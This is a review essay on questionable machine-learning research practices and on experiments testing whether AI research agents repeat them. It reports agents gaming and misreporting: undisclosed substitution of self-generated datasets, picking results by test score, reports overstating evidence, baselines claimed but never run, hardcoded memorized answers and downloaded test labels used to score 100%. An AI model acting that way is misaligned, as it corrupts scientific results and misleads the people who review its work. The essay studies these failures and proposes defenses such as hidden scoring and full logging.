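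Most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some cases. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code and data behind research on predicting civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. After correction, the complex models were not substantively better. Reading the papers alone would not have revealed any of these errors.

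Leakage in applied science is a less direct precedent for research agents than weak baselines are. These scientists had the whole dataset while they built their models, whereas contestants in a benchmark contest work with data that someone else has prepared, with the test answers withheld. An agent working on a locked benchmark is in the same position as those contestants, but one that collects and splits its own data can make all eight of the scientists' errors.

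### A catalogue of 44 practices

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 ways in which a reported result can mislead or become impossible to check, short of outright fraud in nearly every case. Most involve letting test data influence the model, choosing favourable conditions after seeing the results, or misreporting what happened. They judge that 26 of the 44 could plausibly happen by accident. Some need a company with a product, such as refusing outsiders access to a model or changing it without notice. An agent could do many of the others, including these:

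| Practice | What an agent might do | Plausible by accident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden seed | Train with many seeds and keep the best run | No |
| Baseline nerfing | Tune its own method more than the baseline | Yes |
| Over-hyping | Keep tuning after seeing the test score | Yes |
| Subset hacking | Narrow the benchmark until its method wins | No |
| Harness hacking | Try several scoring programs and keep the kindest | No |
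| Contamination laundering | Train on text from a model that had learned the test answers | Yes |
| Superfluous cog | Credit a gain to a part that has no effect | Yes |
| File drawer | Leave failed experiments out of its report | No |

The last column reflects the judgment of Leech and colleagues, which is too strict about golden seeds. Picard pointed out that people can search for a lucky seed without meaning to. An agent that hill-climbs can do the same.

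For agents, it matters more whether a practice raises the score they are rewarded for. Golden seeds and over-hyping raise it directly. Subset and harness hacking do too, but developers can prevent them by locking the evaluation. Leaving out failures and inventing explanations don't change a benchmark score, so an agent rewarded only for its score would have no incentive to do either, although it might copy these practices from the human papers in its training data. It would have an incentive if people or other models graded its written reports.

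The catalogue shows that these things can happen and gives examples of many of them. Leech and colleagues don't estimate how often they happen or how much they inflate results.

### What researchers report about their own experiments

Surveys can reveal research habits that papers don't mention. Bouthillier and Varoquaux sent a short questionnaire to authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, and reported the answers in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*. The response rates were 35.6% and 48.6%, respectively.

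The great majority of those with experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, and almost half of these had done it by hand. They typically trained fewer than 50 models to tune three to five settings. They usually had about four baselines, and most had tuned these too. They typically reported four results per model on each task, and about half used a different seed for each experiment.

With four runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 times the standard deviation across runs. A gain therefore has to be about 1.4 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance, and many published gains are smaller. Varoquaux attributes the small number of runs to the cost of training. Agents face the same cost for each run, but the experiment by Si and colleagues already included 500 ideas, ten times as many attempts as a typical author reported.

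The answers about baselines are more favourable than the reruns and the fluid audit suggest. This may be partly because more than half of the authors didn't reply, and careful authors may have been more likely to do so. An author who spent an afternoon tuning the baseline and a month tuning the new method could also truthfully report having tuned the baseline.

### Checklists and code policies

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three remedies that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The organizers asked researchers to share the code for accepted papers, invited volunteers to reproduce papers, and required every author to fill in a checklist about methods and reporting.

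The clearest change was that 74.4% of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from fewer than half in 2018, although sharing it was voluntary. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers. Reviewers noted that code was available in 5,298 reviews, but they had looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. About a third of reviewers called the checklist answers useful. On the checklist, 87% of authors said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, yet 36% answered that error bars did not apply to their paper. Since only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, many of the 36% must have had experiments. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers.

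The checklist has since become stricter about disclosure. The 2024 version, quoted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), tells authors to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, such as starting weights or the division of the data. The organizers now reject papers without review if they lack a checklist. However, the instructions reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) still let authors answer "No" to the question about error bars, and so report results from a single seed, if they give a reason. One suggested reason is that error bars would take too much computation.

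Longer-term data suggest that checklists changed little. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracked how many empirical papers at five conferences from 2014 to 2024 documented seven items needed for reproduction. Documentation improved, but it was already improving before checklists were introduced, and the improvement did not systematically speed up afterward. The comparison can't rule out that progress would have slowed without the checklists.

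Shared code also doesn't always work. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 complaints about reproducibility that users had posted on the code pages of 1,149 conference papers, out of 12,686 papers considered. The other papers may be sound, or nobody may have tried their code. Organizers of one conference have started to use AI agents to check reproducibility. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), agents attempted 133 results and failed to run 85, but they judged that 68 of those 85 required no fixes from the authors. The most common obstacle was that full reproduction would have taken too much time or computing power. Of the 48 results that did run, 3 still needed the authors' attention because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

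### Runs that never reach the paper

No checklist or code policy recovers experiments that a researcher discarded. If a paper reports four runs, readers can't tell whether the researcher made four or four hundred, so they can't calculate the selection effect from the text. The original NeurIPS checklist, hosted on a McGill University page, included items on the range of hyperparameters considered and the method for choosing among them. This information helps, but the author still decides which attempts to count.

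McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Authors then have much less reason to hide a failure. Few researchers would welcome this for exploratory work, where the plan changes often. It suits final comparisons better, and the developers of a research agent could commit in advance to the baseline, seeds and tuning budget for those.

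Developers can also have the scaffold log every run, including the failures, a record that no conference has managed to get from human researchers. An auditor could then count the attempts directly, but one who sees only the agent's written report would be no better off than the reader of a human paper.

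## Experiments on how agents choose what to report

Auditors of human research rarely learn which options a researcher passed over. With an agent, experimenters can set the options, change one detail and see whether the agent's choice changes. Luo and colleagues did this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a project from first idea to finished paper. They tested how each system chose benchmarks and measures of success, handled test data and decided which result to report.

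### A puzzle no model had seen

Luo and colleagues invented a task for these tests, called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, because language models have read about the popular benchmarks. An agent might choose a popular benchmark because it is famous rather than because it is easy, or score well on it because it remembers the answers. Each item in the new task is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions, for example that the row contains exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and its number of squares is even. A program has to learn the rule from labelled rows.

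Because the researchers wrote the rules, they knew how hard each dataset was and how high an honest score could go. They could also change one feature of a test, such as the order of a list, and keep everything else the same.

### Easy benchmarks, or the first four

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. They gave the datasets meaningless five-letter names, shuffled them in every run and asked each system to choose four to evaluate its method on. The only clue to difficulty was a "best earlier score" for each dataset, which they set higher for the easier ones. In a control condition, they left these scores out.

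The AI Scientist v2 produced 1,000 research ideas in each condition and named its datasets in about a third of them. Without the earlier scores, it chose almost evenly from five tiers of difficulty, with 18.0% of its choices from the easiest tier and 23.3% from the hardest. With the scores, 47.1% came from the easiest tier and 15.9% from the hardest. Agent Laboratory favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. It took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, and removing the earlier scores hardly changed that share.

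The AI Scientist v2 chose its benchmarks before running any experiment, so although the first result resembles a researcher picking flattering data, the system couldn't have known where its own method would do well. A high earlier score is also harder to beat, even if the final number looks better. The instructions may also have contributed, because they called for an explanation of how the chosen benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", although they also called for an algorithm that copes with rules of varying complexity. Both conditions used the same instructions, so the increase from 18.0% to 47.1% must come from the displayed scores.

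### No peeking, but undisclosed substitutes

The second test was designed to catch systems that train on test data. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of them, and could score clearly higher only by using information about which labels were flipped. In half of the runs, they also flipped training labels.

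They found no peeking in 20 runs of each system. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% maximum once, scoring 71%, but its code showed that it had used only part of the data, and luck can easily add a point on a smaller test set. The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four runs, but in those runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself. Agent Laboratory also generated its own dataset in one run, and it logged faster training as the reason.

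The finished papers did not always mention these substitutions, and Agent Laboratory's never did. A reader could have seen perfect accuracy reported on a benchmark where no legitimate method could exceed 70%. A news item from Library Learning Space (2026) describes the systems as "making up data", which is true of the datasets, but the systems did run experiments on them rather than invent the results.

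The paper states that neither system peeked at test data, and its scores and code checks support that. But Kasirzadeh (2025), in a short talk about the work, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, said that the systems do peek, and the written summary of the talk repeats the claim. The trap would miss milder leakage, though, because a program tuned on a few test scores might gain half a point and stay well below the limit. Eight of Agent Laboratory's 20 programs scored 56% or less, so they had learned too little for a small gain to show.

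The third test offered two measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues could lower the shape measure more than the colour measure by mislabeling some of the rows with all four shapes, and do the reverse by mislabeling rows with all four colours. A simple program scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the colour measure in one setting, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the other. A system that selected results to make its performance look better would report only the higher figure in each setting.

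Neither system did so consistently. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which gave the higher score each time, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither and used other measures, including some it had devised itself. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

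### Picking the winner by its test score

The fourth test produced the clearest failure. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to judge which one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on the test set as in training and validation. They reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so that the weakest candidate in training and validation now had the highest test score. A judge that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate as before. The table shows how often each system chose each candidate in 200 trials per condition.

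| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

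The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate under the original scores and chose it about half the time after the reversal. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction but still preferred the candidate with the best training and validation results. The 200 trials are ten repetitions of 20 projects, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent trials would, but the shift is far too large for that to matter much.

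The experiment shows what drives the choice but doesn't measure how much it would inflate the reported score, which the formula for the best of k runs can roughly estimate. On 10,000 test rows, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.46 points, so the best of five equally good programs would score about half a point too high. If an agent cut the test set to 500 rows, the best would score about 2.4 points too high. The undisclosed subsampling in the second test could therefore make selection by test score considerably more harmful.

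### The scaffold or the model?

One could object that the developers of both systems caused this failure. Their scaffolds showed the judge the test scores, which are ordinarily hidden until the end. A language model asked to pick the most promising candidate from all the results has some reason to count the test score, because the test set was twice the size of the validation set and gives a more precise measurement. Choosing by test score may even find the best program. The error is reporting that same score in the paper as though it had played no part in the choice. Developers could prevent this by withholding test scores from the judge, without changing the model.

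But language models have also read many warnings against selecting on test data, and a competent researcher in the judge's position would have ignored those scores. Luo and colleagues ran no version in which the judge was explicitly told to ignore them, so their results can't show how much of the fault lies with the scaffold and how much with the model. This matters less for the comparison with human researchers than it may seem, because people who tuned on test sets could also see scores that they should have ignored.

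The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini because Anthropic had retired the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Today's models are far more capable. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs by six newer combinations of model and scaffold, with models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. A pair of language models searched the logs for 14 kinds of violation. On 60 other runs that human experts had annotated, 87% of the violations the pair flagged matched one the experts had found.

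Twenty percent of the runs were on tasks adapted from Kaggle contests. The agents were told not to use the test answers to develop their methods, but they could open the folder containing the answers and run a scoring program. In 88% of these runs, the auditors found that the agent had let evaluation data shape its method or had exploited the scoring program. The first category is broad, since it includes repeatedly adjusting a method in response to test scores. The objection about design applies here too, because the agents could get feedback from the scoring program at any time, but the problem persisted with better models.

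The most common violations were in the written reports. In more than half of the 3,964 findings, the agent misdescribed work it had actually done or made claims that went beyond its evidence. In one run, an agent combined several image classifiers and tested how stable its selection was by repeating it on 40 resampled versions of the data. One network was selected 38 times, another 25 and a third 22. The agent later added a fourth network without repeating the check, yet it wrote in its report that the core of the selection had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples. A sentence like that doesn't raise a benchmark score, so pressure to raise the score is unlikely to explain it. The agent may have learned the habit from human papers, or from training that rewarded convincing answers.

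In another comparison, newer models did no better than slightly older ones. Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers in *Into the Unknown*. A language model checked the submissions against integrity criteria, such as whether each reported value came from a recorded output and whether the described method matched the code. Claude Fable 5 passed 66.5% of these criteria and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65.3%. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that only 21 of the 135 submissions met the strict standard of passing every integrity criterion that counted.

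Agents can also report results that weaken their own claims. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a study of 936 agents that shared a chat system and a server for their papers over 12 weeks, in which agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that in the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Other agents could read and rerun their work, which may have encouraged candour. When the evaluation relied only on a paper's text, agents often overstated null findings.

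### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested how well an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 agent projects, half of which had it. Leakage and misuse of measures were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted examples of these by altering the code and logs. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each project had the fault.

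It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, about as often as a coin flip, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The improvement was largest for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%. It also caught 67% of the true cases of selection by test score, up from 32%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for any research that agents do on their own.

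An accuracy of 74% is less useful than it seems, because even with full access the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have it, so a person would still need to check each one. The test also assumed complete logs, and an agent that can edit its own logs could remove the evidence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, found a similar gap between papers and the work behind them. They had three agents write 117 computer science papers. An automatic reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers, written with Opus 4.6, about the same average score as conference submissions by humans. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored every agent lower, by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. The two sets of scores came from different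 reviewing systems, so access may not explain the whole drop. But the researchers also inspected every paper themselves and found results or settings that didn't match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. These rates differ too much for an average across agents to be meaningful.

### When the code is better than the idea

Selecting by score creates another problem if people treat the winning program as evidence for the idea behind it. Ning and colleagues measured how large this problem is by comparing a chosen program with fresh implementations of the same idea. Their main experiment used 18 small classification tasks, each with four fixed ideas, such as stopping training early or filtering the input variables. Agents worked either under tight limits or with more freedom, and for each idea they wrote five programs for the selection stage and twelve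 more for comparison. The table gives the average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points.

| | Tight limits | More freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen program, data used for selection | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Chosen program, other data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, other data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A team that judged the idea by the first row would expect several times the gain that a new implementation delivers. The team could find the drop from the first row to the second by using a fresh test set, but somebody would have to write the program again to find the drop from the second to the third.

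Part of the second drop came from fresh programs that crashed or ran out of time. These counted as heavy losses, whereas the chosen program was already known to run. When Ning and colleagues kept only programs that ran and followed the idea, the chosen program's advantage fell from 0.38 to 0.29 points under tight limits and from 0.45 to 0.33 with more freedom. The 0.33-point advantage was no longer clearly different from zero, and removing a single task reduced it to 0.01.

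These were secondary results. The four primary tests measured whether a different selection rule, such as judging each idea by the average of five programs instead of by one, would lead to better ideas. None found a significant difference. The estimates ranged from -0.14 to 0.14 points, with wide margins of error, and the rules often did equally well because the ideas were close in quality. The experiment therefore supports caution about the size of reported gains, but it doesn't show that agents pursue worse ideas when they rely on a single program. It also covered only DeepSeek models and small tables of data, so the effect could be larger or smaller when agents train language models.

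### The missing experiment on baselines

Weak baselines account for many of the failures in human research, but no published experiment appears to have tested separately whether agents tune a baseline less than their own method. Siow and colleagues told their auditors to check that baselines had a matching budget, but they counted violations together with other ways of designing a test to favour one side.

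The nearest evidence covers which baselines agents choose and whether they run them, but not tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that all three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their papers discussed newer ones. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for baselines it had never run. Each agent also left out parts of its experimental plan, such as a promised baseline, in 18% to 33% of its papers. A human reviewer would object to all of these practices.

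Lack of skill is an unlikely excuse. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading scientific journals, each of which had introduced a new deep learning method. They asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable model for each task within a short time limit and without pretrained networks. They measured its strength as

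(baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

where the trivial score comes from a fixed guess, such as always naming the most common class. A value of 1 means that the baseline matches the published method. The median over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and on 12 of them the baseline matched or beat the published method. The agent could usually read the published score in the task's documentation, which gave it a target, but it had no access to the test answers. A current model can evidently build a strong rival when that is its assignment. An agent trying to show that its own method wins has a different assignment.

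Agents' gains do not always depend on a neglected baseline, either. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve on 20 published methods, ten of which their inventors had already tuned. The researchers also ran the same agent with the same computing budget but let it only tune the existing method, which amounts to giving the baseline equal effort. Tuning alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain. But the researchers imposed this fair comparison. To learn what an agent does when left to itself, they would have to give it two methods of known equal quality, present one as its own invention, and count how many tuning runs it gives each, with and without a reward for winning.

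## Experiments on whether agents overfit the scores they reuse

An agent that never sees the test set can still overfit if it repeatedly revises its work to raise its validation score, sometimes over hundreds of attempts, and then submits the highest-scoring version. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether gains made this way carry over to new data. Their results differed, partly because their agents worked under different conditions.

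### Validation scores that rose while test scores stalled

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 22 of the simpler contests in MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 old Kaggle contests. An agent works on each contest alone and wins a medal if its test score would have earned one against the human entrants. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor.

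Their agents treat the work as a search. A language model drafts several programs, and the scaffold then repeatedly picks one and has the model debug it, improve it or combine it with another. Each program measures its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. Greedy agents always work on the program with the best score so far, while others also explore weaker ones. All the agents submit the program with the highest validation score.

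For a greedy agent called AIDE, the medal rate implied by its validation scores rose throughout the 24 hours, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, an improved greedy agent's real medal rate reached about 53% and then fell, while its validation scores kept rising.

To find out how much the final choice mattered, Toledo and colleagues let the agents search as usual but picked the final program by its test score, which no real entrant could do. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using test scores during the search as well did not further help the two agents that explored more widely. For the two greedy agents, changing only the final choice produced more than 60% of the improvement that came from using test scores for both the search and the final choice.

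Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but part of the 9 to 13 points comes from luck in the test set. Suppose an agent produces three equally good programs, each with an independent 40% chance of a medal. Choosing one using validation data leaves the chance at 40%, but choosing the one with the best test score raises it to 78%. The effect is smaller in practice because real candidates resemble one another.

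In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) measured this bias in a different setting. Coding agents wrote programs that play games, and the researchers later tested the saved versions on game instances the agents had never seen. When they picked the best version for one game and scored it on the same instances, it beat the version the agent had submitted by a median of 0.05 on their scale. When they used half of the instances to pick the version and the other half to score it, the difference shrank to 0.01.

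Some newer agents also lose fewer medals at the final step. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports on 450 runs, of which 330 produced a medal-winning program at some point. The agents still had such a program in 311 runs when the search ended, and in 319 after a final review of earlier candidates. Choosing by test score would have raised the medal rate by only 2.4 percentage points. The models and search method differed from those of Toledo and colleagues, so the improvement may not be due to better selection.

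### Taking the score out of the agent's hands

Several members of the same team later proposed another explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the validation scores had been unreliable from the start, because each program computed its own score and could split the data in its own way. A program could look better than others because its validation examples were easier or because its scoring code had a bug.

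One example comes from a contest to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person will prefer. An agent's program stored the true outcomes as words but configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned an error of exactly zero, whatever the program predicted. No working program can beat that score, so a search that relies on it will keep the faulty program to the end.

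Their remedy, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows.

1. Before the search begins, the researchers randomly divide the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. All programs in all runs use the same split.
2. The agent sees the answers for the training part only.
3. A separate program scores each candidate on the search part and tells the agent only the score.
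4. When time runs out, the system picks the candidate that does best on the final part, which played no role in the search. The contest's own test set then measures that candidate.

They tested the system on 30 Kaggle contests with eight graphics processors and three runs per contest. The table shows the agents' average percentile rank among the contest entries, where 100 is first place.

| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
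| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| By the agent's own program | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

These averages have standard errors of about 4 points, so the rise from 71.8 to 76.0 is not conclusive by itself. But all six versions of the system that used hidden scoring improved by 1.2 to 6.7 points between 24 and 72 hours, while the version without it stalled.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also checked whether the agents had overfit the search data. If they had, choosing the final program by its search score should have given worse test results than choosing it by its score on data the search had not used. The two methods gave nearly the same test results, and those results kept improving with both. The team concluded that noisy evaluation, rather than overfitting, had caused the earlier decline, but warned that overfitting might appear with more computing power.

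The results after three hours support this conclusion. Hidden scoring was 16.5 points ahead by then, 15.0 points ahead after 24 hours and 19.7 points ahead after 72. Overfitting through reuse should start small and grow with the number of attempts, whereas a faulty score can mislead the search from the first comparison.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the remedy worked, because the researchers introduced the fixed split, the hidden answers and the outside scorer together. The separate data for the final choice apparently contributed little, since choosing by the search score did almost as well. Hiding the answers also prevents an agent from inflating its score on purpose, so some of what the researchers call noise may have been reward hacking.

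Hidden scoring also can't help when the answers are public. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, the same system beat the best published result on 11. The researchers read the code and found data leakage or other unfair advantages in 5 of the 11. On a task about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the published test answers, built a lookup table from them, and scored 100%. The previous best was 78%.

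### Passing on a method in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues started from the opposite question of why people had overfitted so little. Their explanation was that successful methods have short descriptions. To test this on agents, they chose eight tasks, ranging from predicting incomes to training a small language model, and assigned three roles to separate copies of Claude Opus.

- The explorer repeatedly changes a training program and asks for its validation score. It cannot see the validation examples.
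- The compressor reads the explorer's logs and best program, then describes the method in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens.
- The reproducer receives only the prompt, the training data and some basic code. It writes its own program and may not tune it.

One 64-token prompt named a small pretrained language model, an optimizer and a few settings in plain English. Another described a custom network in dense shorthand, such as "12L" for 12 layers.

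The researchers saved a checkpoint whenever the explorer reached a new best validation score, which gave them 41. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of these checkpoints. The other three were in image classification. The explorer's scores on a holdout set it never saw also stayed close to its validation scores.

However, the 5% margin is generous. It is relative, so if an explorer reaches 94% accuracy, any reproducer above about 89% counts as a match. On a film-review sentiment task, where the agents' best models reached about 94%, reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 91.1% and would probably have passed. On a task with artificial gene data, a blank prompt gave 61.8%, far below the agents' best of about 75%, so the description clearly mattered. The test is better at confirming large gains than the small ones that many papers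 report.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, as in the stricter version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on the holdout set as it had with full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Most of the agents' progress apparently came from changes large enough to detect with yes-or-no feedback.

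### When agents can see the validation answers

Bertran and colleagues then tried to provoke overfitting. They told the explorer to maximize its validation score by any means and gave it the validation examples with their answers. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers working from a 128-token prompt failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, always falling short by more than 5%. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so the method would be a useful but imperfect way to detect overfitting.

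The agents had trained their models on the validation examples, which is data leakage and can succeed at the first attempt. They had not gradually overfit to the validation set through repeated scoring. The experiment therefore shows that the alarm catches crude exploitation, but it provides little evidence about the milder overfitting that Toledo and colleagues suspected.

For some tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by changing the data. They cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabeled 10% of the training and validation images. They cut the ImageNet validation set from 25,000 images to 500. On three tasks, they changed only the instructions and the access to examples, and the agents still trained on the validation data.

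Agents can exploit visible answers without such aggressive instructions. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited, using an automatic transcript of the recitation. The agents could see the answers used for scoring. In three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program, mostly to memorize answers. Claude Code wrote none in three runs, and its average error was about ten times as high.

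In a follow-up study, the researchers added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization stopped, and Codex lost its large lead on the visible data. Its general method still identified and divided verses better than Claude Code's on the held-out recordings, so its program was sound apart from the memorized answers. Because the researchers made these changes together, the study doesn't show which one stopped the memorization.

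The clearest case of overfitting through repeated scoring comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026). An agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks by running only 32 of them. It had results from six models, and after each attempt it saw how well its method predicted each model's score from the other five models' results. As the agent tried 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. One model gives only a rough estimate of the true error, but the improvement on the original six clearly did not transfer to the seventh.

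### Which conditions matter

The table compares the main experiments. The sizes in the two rows with eight tasks leave out the language model, which had 5 million tokens of validation text in both.

| Experiment | Who computed the score | Could the agent see the validation answers? | Validation data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle contests, no hidden scoring | The agent's own program | Yes | Varied | Test results stalled or fell |
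| Kaggle contests, hidden scoring | An outside program | No | 10% of the labelled data | Test results kept improving |
| Eight tasks, neutral instructions | An outside program | No | 5,000 to 50,000 examples | Little sign of overfitting |
| Eight tasks, "at all costs" | A fixed program | Yes | 200 to 5,000 examples | Large gaps at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Quran verses, first study | A fixed program | Yes | At most 258 recordings | One of two agents memorized answers |
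| Choosing 32 of 107 tasks | A fixed program | Yes | Six models | The validation gain did not transfer |

Every experiment with visible answers had problems, while those with hidden answers showed steady progress or little overfitting. This is the strongest pattern in the table, but the experiments with visible answers often also had small validation sets or unreliable scores. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

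The size of the validation set clearly matters when the set has as few as six models. A larger set isn't always better, though, because each evaluation uses time that the agent could spend on another idea. *RoboPhD* (2026) compared validation sets of 100 and 200 examples under a fixed limit of 1,500 evaluations. With the smaller set, one system could try about 13 candidates instead of 7. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons, so the benefit of trying more candidates outweighed the extra noise.

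The number of attempts alone doesn't predict whether agents overfit. The explorers in the study by Bertran and colleagues tried up to several hundred times without obvious harm, whereas 34 attempts were enough to overfit six models. More attempts are dangerous mainly when scores are noisy. In one trial of automated alignment research, unlimited submissions also gave agents a chance to pick lucky seeds. Instructions matter too, but the two agents in the Quran study behaved differently under the same instructions.

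The agents' results may appear to conflict with the human record largely because of differences in who computes the score. When scoring is hidden, agents are in much the same position as human entrants on Kaggle, where the host kept the answers and calculated every score, and the agents' results look more like the human ones. Bespoke Labs keeps final scoring out of agents' hands in AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 tasks on which agents see validation scores for 24 hours but a private test determines their result.

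Even with reliable scores, reusing the same examples can limit an agent's performance. Huang and Xiao replaced the game instances that agents used for validation partway through their sessions. The success rate of the submitted programs rose by 12.4 points. Twelve pairs of runs were started, and all nine that finished showed an improvement. Agents seldom looked for new evidence on their own. In 65 of 91 sessions on one game, the final check used only instances the agent had already tried. Agents made 21 claims about their final success rates, and 18 were too high.

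Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the same search data for 72 hours and found no such harm. Their agents couldn't inspect that data, while the game-playing agents could watch each instance and write rules for it. That difference might explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested it.

### Why luck alone is a reproducibility failure

Developers need to know whether noise or memorization caused a false gain, because averaging more measurements reduces noise but doesn't remove memorized answers. The cause matters less to anyone who relies on the reported score, because in both cases the score is higher than a new test would give, and a decision based on it may be wrong.

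*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how to divide a winner's lead into quality and luck. Suppose an agent scores k candidates on fresh validation data. Let σ be the standard deviation of their measured scores, and let h² be the share of the variance that comes from real differences in quality. With scores that follow a bell curve, the winner's average lead over the average candidate is

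σ · c(k) = h² · σ · c(k) + (1 − h²) · σ · c(k)

where c(k) is again the expected largest of k standard draws. The first term on the right is real and the second is luck. With 20 candidates, a standard deviation of 1 point and h² of one half, the winner appears to lead by 1.87 points but is really only about 0.93 points better. For the fully trained networks in Jordan's experiment, h² was only about 0.05. No model has to memorize anything for luck to produce such a lead.

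Noise can also lead an agent to make its program worse. Suppose a change really lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 0.1 points. If most of an agent's ideas are harmful and it keeps every change that appears to help, its program can get worse while its validation score rises. This could produce the pattern that Toledo and colleagues saw in their longest runs, even without memorization.

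A lucky score can also block later progress. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes a system for improving AI agents in which an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80% by chance. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. When the researchers averaged 16 trials per candidate instead of using one, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best result rose from 64.8% to 72.7%, but each validation required 16 times as much computation.

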